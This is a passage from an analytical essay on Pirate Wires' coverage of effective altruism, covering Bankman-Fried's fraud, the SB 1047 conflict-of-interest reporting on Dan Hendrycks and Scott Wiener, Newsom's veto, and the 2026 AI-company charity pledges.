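Solana was less comfortable with Altman's victory than his insults suggest. The technology industry had mourned Altman as if he were Steve Jobs, and Solana thought the "groupthink" left little room for obvious questions, such as who had designed OpenAI's corporate structure. He also worried about Microsoft, because a year earlier he had warned of an alliance between government and the big technology companies, and now his friends were cheering for one of those companies to take control of the most important AI developer. He asked what this would mean for censorship and competition, and why nobody seemed to care. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote. He still concluded that OpenAI would "probably" be better off with Microsoft than with the directors.

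These doubts are to Solana's credit, but they weaken his main argument. He holds that small, insular groups all fall into the same irrational psychology, whatever they believe. If the industry that rallied to Altman was also a cult, then calling the directors a cult does not explain what was wrong with their decision.

### From FTX to the movement

Solana could easily have brought FTX into the essay. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks before the firing, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the conviction had added to unease inside OpenAI about effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's businesses had also invested in Anthropic, the company Toner had praised. Roberts made the connection in Fortune on 20 November, writing that for the second November in a row, a startup founded by a man named Sam had fallen into crisis, and that both companies had links to effective altruism. He thought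 the movement's language at FTX had been "flimflam to justify robbing people," but that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to events at OpenAI.

FTX would have been an odd fit for Solana's argument. He thought OpenAI's directors went wrong because they had no money at stake, but Bankman-Fried had billions. The fraud raises a different suspicion, that people who judge actions by their results will lie and steal when they expect enough good to come of it. Someone who earns money for himself gets less out of each additional million, so he has a reason to be cautious. But someone who plans to give it all away can tell himself that the last million will do as much good as the first, so a bet with a high average payoff may seem worth taking even if it will probably end in ruin. The same reasoning could easily lead him to bet other people's money.

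The financial journalist David Morris argues in *Stealing the Future* (2025) that effective altruism caused the fraud. According to Beck's review in Lawfare, Morris thinks greed and negligence played a part, but that the main cause was an "ends justify the means" hubris that Bankman-Fried learned from the movement. The best evidence for this, in Beck's view, is Bankman-Fried's 20-minute speech at his sentencing. Showing remorse might have helped him, but he repeated his bank-run defense instead. Morris infers that Bankman-Fried still believed his ends had justified his actions. That may be so, though a defendant who hopes to appeal has other reasons not to confess.

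Beck accepts that effective altruism may have shaped Bankman-Fried's outlook, but does not think Morris has shown that it was the dominant influence. Morris also describes him as an addictive gambler, which might explain the risks he took without any philosophy. Beck compares him with Elizabeth Holmes of the medical startup Theranos, who was not an effective altruist but also believed that faking success would lead to a breakthrough that benefited the world. Bankman-Fried has since presented himself from prison as a Republican and praised the Trump administration in the hope of a pardon, so his beliefs may always have been a matter of convenience. The comparison with Holmes is the weakest of these arguments, because it shows that founders can commit this sort of fraud without effective altruism but leaves open whether effective altruism contributed to this one.

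Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the movement. Within days of the bankruptcy, Moskovitz, whom Solana would later treat as one of the villains of the OpenAI affair, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behavior or "provided a convenient rationalization" for it, and that "Either is bad" (quoted in Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*). He left out the possibility that Bankman-Fried felt no need to justify himself and used the movement mainly to impress other people. Bankman-Fried's admission to Vox that his talk of ethics was mostly a front supports this reading, if he can be believed.

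MacAskill answered on Twitter that if FTX's leaders had misused customers' money, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community." He cited warnings against "ends justify the means" reasoning in his own book and in other writings from the movement. These warnings predated the collapse, so he had not invented the principle in response to it. But a movement's members may take away something different from what it writes down, and Bankman-Fried had learned from MacAskill to think of a fortune as a way of doing good. MacAskill partly conceded the point. He had once considered worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas speculative, and now thought he had probably been wrong.

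MacAskill conceded more about prestige. Some of the goodwill toward Bankman-Fried came from ideas that MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and he wrote that "if that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." The charge about prestige has the best evidence behind it, because it does not depend on knowing what Bankman-Fried believed. As Beaty and Gamboa describe, Bankman-Fried gave an interview for a YouTube video called "The Most Generous Billionaire," and FTX promised 1 percent of its fees to good causes. A swindler can borrow the reputation of any respected cause, so this is weak evidence against the movement's ideas but stronger evidence against its leaders' judgment. When MacAskill posted his statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why he had helped Bankman-Fried approach Musk about putting billions of dollars into Twitter.

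## How did it report on AI safety organizations with ties to the movement?

Pirate Wires did its most solid reporting on the movement in July 2024, when Gorrell asked who might profit from a California bill on AI safety. He found a conflict of interest, and within a week the man who had it agreed to give up his shares. Neither that article nor one attacking the bill's author later that summer mentions FTX. Bankman-Fried did come up in the outlet's articles of July and August 2026, when employees of AI companies were about to have far more money to give away than he ever had.

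### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the final version would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm and be able to shut down the models they controlled. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill with three outside groups as co-sponsors, which in California means they helped draft and promote it. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that believes AI could cause human extinction.

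Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that made AI safety tools. Pirate Wires (2024) published the article on 19 July, three days after Gray Swan's public launch. Gorrell reasoned that audits would create demand for safety testing, that Gray Swan could sell the tools for it, and that Hendrycks might therefore profit from a market he had helped create.

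Much of this was on the public record. Hendrycks had defended the bill online soon after Wiener introduced it and had testified for it on 2 July, and Gray Swan's website named him as co-founder and chief strategy advisor. Gorrell had less support for his claim that the center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name." He quotes Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, who had said on a podcast that the group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call." Calvin had an interest in playing down his group's role, but the other co-sponsors also contributed. One of them, the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action, came up with the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander gave the supporters' version of events.

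Hendrycks denied the conflict before the article came out. He said the audits would resemble those of the accounting firm PwC and would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its testing was good enough. Offering such audits was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan, he wrote, and he had no part in any such work. Pirate Wires called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst." Gorrell's complaint that Hendrycks disclaimed only an intention and did not rule the audits out is a quibble. His better point is that auditors need data, which a tool like Gray Swan's Shade could collect. Hendrycks could therefore be telling the truth about audits and still stand to gain from the bill.

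Gorrell then speculated that Gray Swan might end up setting the standards everyone used to judge whether AI models were safe. He also believed that its British government contract, worth about £129,000, put it in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in the United Kingdom, though such a small contract is weak evidence for that.

The outlet later added two editor's notes. The first corrected a claim that the bill would let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, designate the auditors. The mistake was significant because an agency with that power could have steered business toward a company whose co-founder had helped with the law. The second note concerned the order of events. Calvin told the outlet that the center set up its lobbying arm after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor." In the revised article, Wiener contacts the center, the center creates the lobbying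 arm, and then Wiener asks the arm to co-sponsor, which does not quite match Calvin's words. In both versions Wiener approached the center first, so it is hard to see the bill as something Hendrycks invented to create customers.

Gorrell also reported that the center had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which he offered as a sign of its closeness to effective altruism. Readers could reasonably want to know that, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because Hendrycks would have had the same conflict of interest whoever funded the center.

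On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said it had no position on the bill, did not depend on the bill for its business and would never be a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid advisor. Alexander valued the equity at about $20 million.

Hendrycks gave up a stake worth $20 million to go on promoting the bill, which someone who backed it to get rich would hardly have done. But he did so only after Pirate Wires had written about him, and the size of the stake makes the original conflict look more serious. Alexander blamed "trolls" for trying to turn the shares into a conflict of interest. That seems unfair to Gorrell, who showed that an advocate for a law owned part of a company that might benefit from it. He didn't also need to prove that Hendrycks was greedy.

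### Wiener and the housing money

Later that summer, before the State Assembly voted, the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball asked in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* why Wiener kept defending a bill that much of the technology industry hated. He answered that California's legislators see themselves as the country's only responsible regulators of technology, and that effective altruists had a "longstanding influence" over Wiener.

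The evidence for this influence is mostly about housing. Wiener champions the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns to make it easier to build homes. Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder and had given it around $5 million by late 2023. The nonprofit California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that by the time it sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. Given this relationship, Ball found it "not surprising" that Wiener agreed with effective altruists about AI.

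Ball does not report that any of this money went to Wiener. By his own account the senator was working on housing by 2018 at the latest, so Open Philanthropy may have funded people who already agreed with Wiener. It is also unclear how a shared interest in housing would lead anyone to worry about human extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the same housing bill and later vetoed SB 1047.

Ball gives a better explanation elsewhere in the article. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, politicians wanted advice about AI, and almost all the groups working on AI policy drew their people and money from effective altruism. Legislators listened to them "if only because they were the only ones who showed up." If so, the grants paid for experts to be ready when politicians called, and nobody had to change their opinions for money. Ball contrasts Sacramento with Washington, where the Senate heard from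 more than 150 people with widely differing views and, he believes, calmed down as a result.

The supporters' account fits this reasonably well. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls that his former girlfriend was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way. A few months later, she heard that the senator had taken it to heart. Alexander also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. So people in or near the movement probably did influence Wiener, but they seem to have done so by talking to him.

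Ball also understated the bill's support outside effective altruism. He wrote that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed it, and the opponents did include OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nancy Pelosi. But Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, as did Anthropic after lawmakers amended it, though some of these endorsements may have come too late for Ball to mention. In a poll whose neutral wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25.

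Neither Ball nor Gorrell told readers that Founders Fund, Solana's employer, had bought shares in OpenAI, one of the companies fighting SB 1047. By Ball's reasoning, the shares would explain why Pirate Wires attacked the bill. That conclusion would be unfair, because people who dislike regulation are likely to end up at venture capital firms and at Pirate Wires anyway. Open Philanthropy's grantees deserve the same benefit of the doubt. To show that a grant changed someone's mind, a critic would need further evidence, such as an instruction from the funder or a change of position after the money arrived.

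### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous.

Alexander did not believe him and looked to the governor's donors for an explanation. The investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander also wondered, half seriously, whether Pelosi opposed it because of her AI stocks. Ball had used much the same kind of argument against Wiener, and it has the same weakness here. Alexander admits he doesn't fully understand Conway's opposition, since Conway had no more money in AI than many other investors.

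He had a stronger complaint about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor. Pelosi had cited her criticism of the bill. Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. According to an article that Alexander quotes, neither her essay in Fortune nor the statements from Congress that relied on it disclosed this. That resembles what Gorrell found about Hendrycks, although Brookings notes that the bill exempted small startups.

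Ball was much friendlier after the veto. In an essay that Alexander quotes at length, he called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend of anyone who wants to see positive technological transformation," and said he had consistently written this. But in Pirate Wires he had called the movement's politics part of a "toxic mixture" that threatened technology as a whole.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on the largest AI models. Wiener introduced another bill on them, SB 53, in 2025. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That vote is hard to explain by one senator's old friendships.

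Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," a $1 billion plot by a shadowy network of effective altruists. Sacks claimed far more than Ball had. People who fear for their jobs or privacy have reasons to distrust AI regardless of what anyone spends to persuade them.

### The AI fortunes of 2026

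Pirate Wires could also write fairly neutrally about the movement's money. In July 2026, its *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment to Scale 'AI Safety'* (2026) reported a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. The article explained that the money was a donation, not venture capital, and was about four times what Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. Apart from the quotation marks around "AI Safety" in the headline, the article shows little hostility and treats the funding simply as news. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* specifies that $52 million of the grant depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing power it needs.

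Three weeks later, Pirate Wires ran a far more hostile essay, *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), reprinted from the magazine Compact. Because it is a reprint, it reflects the editors' taste more than their reporting. William Thibeau, who wrote it, directs a military program at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. He believes that people owe more to their families and their country than to strangers, and that effective altruists treat this preference as "an evolutionary defect." He writes that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, and he expects that sum to grow with Anthropic's success.

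Thibeau cites Bankman-Fried's fraud in his second paragraph as the most notable of the scandals that led many effective altruists to drop the name. He draws no lesson from the fraud, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He objects to impartial morality itself, which he thinks would dissolve America "in the name of humanity." But he overstates what that morality demands. In his own summary of Peter Singer's argument, people must prevent suffering when they can do so "at little cost" to themselves, which a parent can do while still loving a daughter more than a stranger.

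Thibeau also tries to discredit the movement by association. He brings in the Zizians, a cult linked to six killings, on the grounds that it splintered from Yudkowsky's Bay Area "rationalist scene." That connection is not evidence of how the grantmakers behave. He wants Congress to demand disclosure of the networks that "fund labs with national security implications," although the money he describes mostly goes from an AI company's owners to charities. He also wants AI systems sold to the government to carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto," a demand presumably aimed at Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which it later listed as a business risk when preparing to go public, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page.

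On 13 August Pirate Wires (2026) published its own article on the subject, *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*. It begins by describing how more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. Many of them were about to become very rich, because both companies planned to go public within a year. Pirate Wires estimated that "well over $100 billion" in shares pledged to charity could then turn into cash, and that much of it would probably pass through a few organizations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

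Pirate Wires mentions FTX as background, writing that effective altruism was fairly well known among technology people but "didn't become broadly recognizable until the spectacular fall of Sam Bankman-Fried." According to the article, commentators then declared the movement lost, but it was now about to recover. The outlet calls Bankman-Fried a "megadonor of charities and the DNC," which again leaves out his gifts to Republicans, but it does not use his fraud to suggest that the new donors are dishonest. It could have mentioned a closer connection, since the Future Fund had also awarded money to Longview. The new pledges also share that fund's weakness of depending on the future value of shares in one or two companies.

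The estimate of $100 billion looks reasonable, though such figures change quickly. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time. In October 2026, a Fortune headline put the co-founders' combined holdings at $200 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $160 billion.

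It is less certain that effective altruists will control the money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and, with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main organizations expected to handle the new giving. Coefficient was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, and at that rate it would need 50 years to spend $100 billion. Much of its work is in global health and animal welfare, so not all new money for Coefficient would go to AI safety. Transformer also notes that Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

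Critics on the left have examined the same funding and reached a different conclusion. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026), Jacob Davis argues that a movement that promised to help distant strangers increasingly pays its own members. The article includes a photograph of Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, whom the fundraising group Manifund had recently hired for its administrative staff despite considerable uproar. Her hiring ties the movement to FTX more directly than anything Pirate Wires wrote about SB 1047 or the AI fortunes. But one appointment is weak evidence of where billions of dollars go, and Coefficient's spending on global health counts against the broader charge.

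On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes an older complaint from socialists, who suspected that people warning about AI were stooges of the technology companies, exaggerating the danger to make the product sound impressive. He thought SB 1047 had answered them, because the bill's supporters had taken on OpenAI, Meta and Google. That was a good answer in 2024, but it is weaker now that so much of the expected money is in shares of AI companies. An AI safety group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's founders has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if nobody asks it to. Hendrycks could deal with his conflict of interest by giving up his stake in one startup, but a safety group would have to turn down some of the largest donors in its field to deal with its own.
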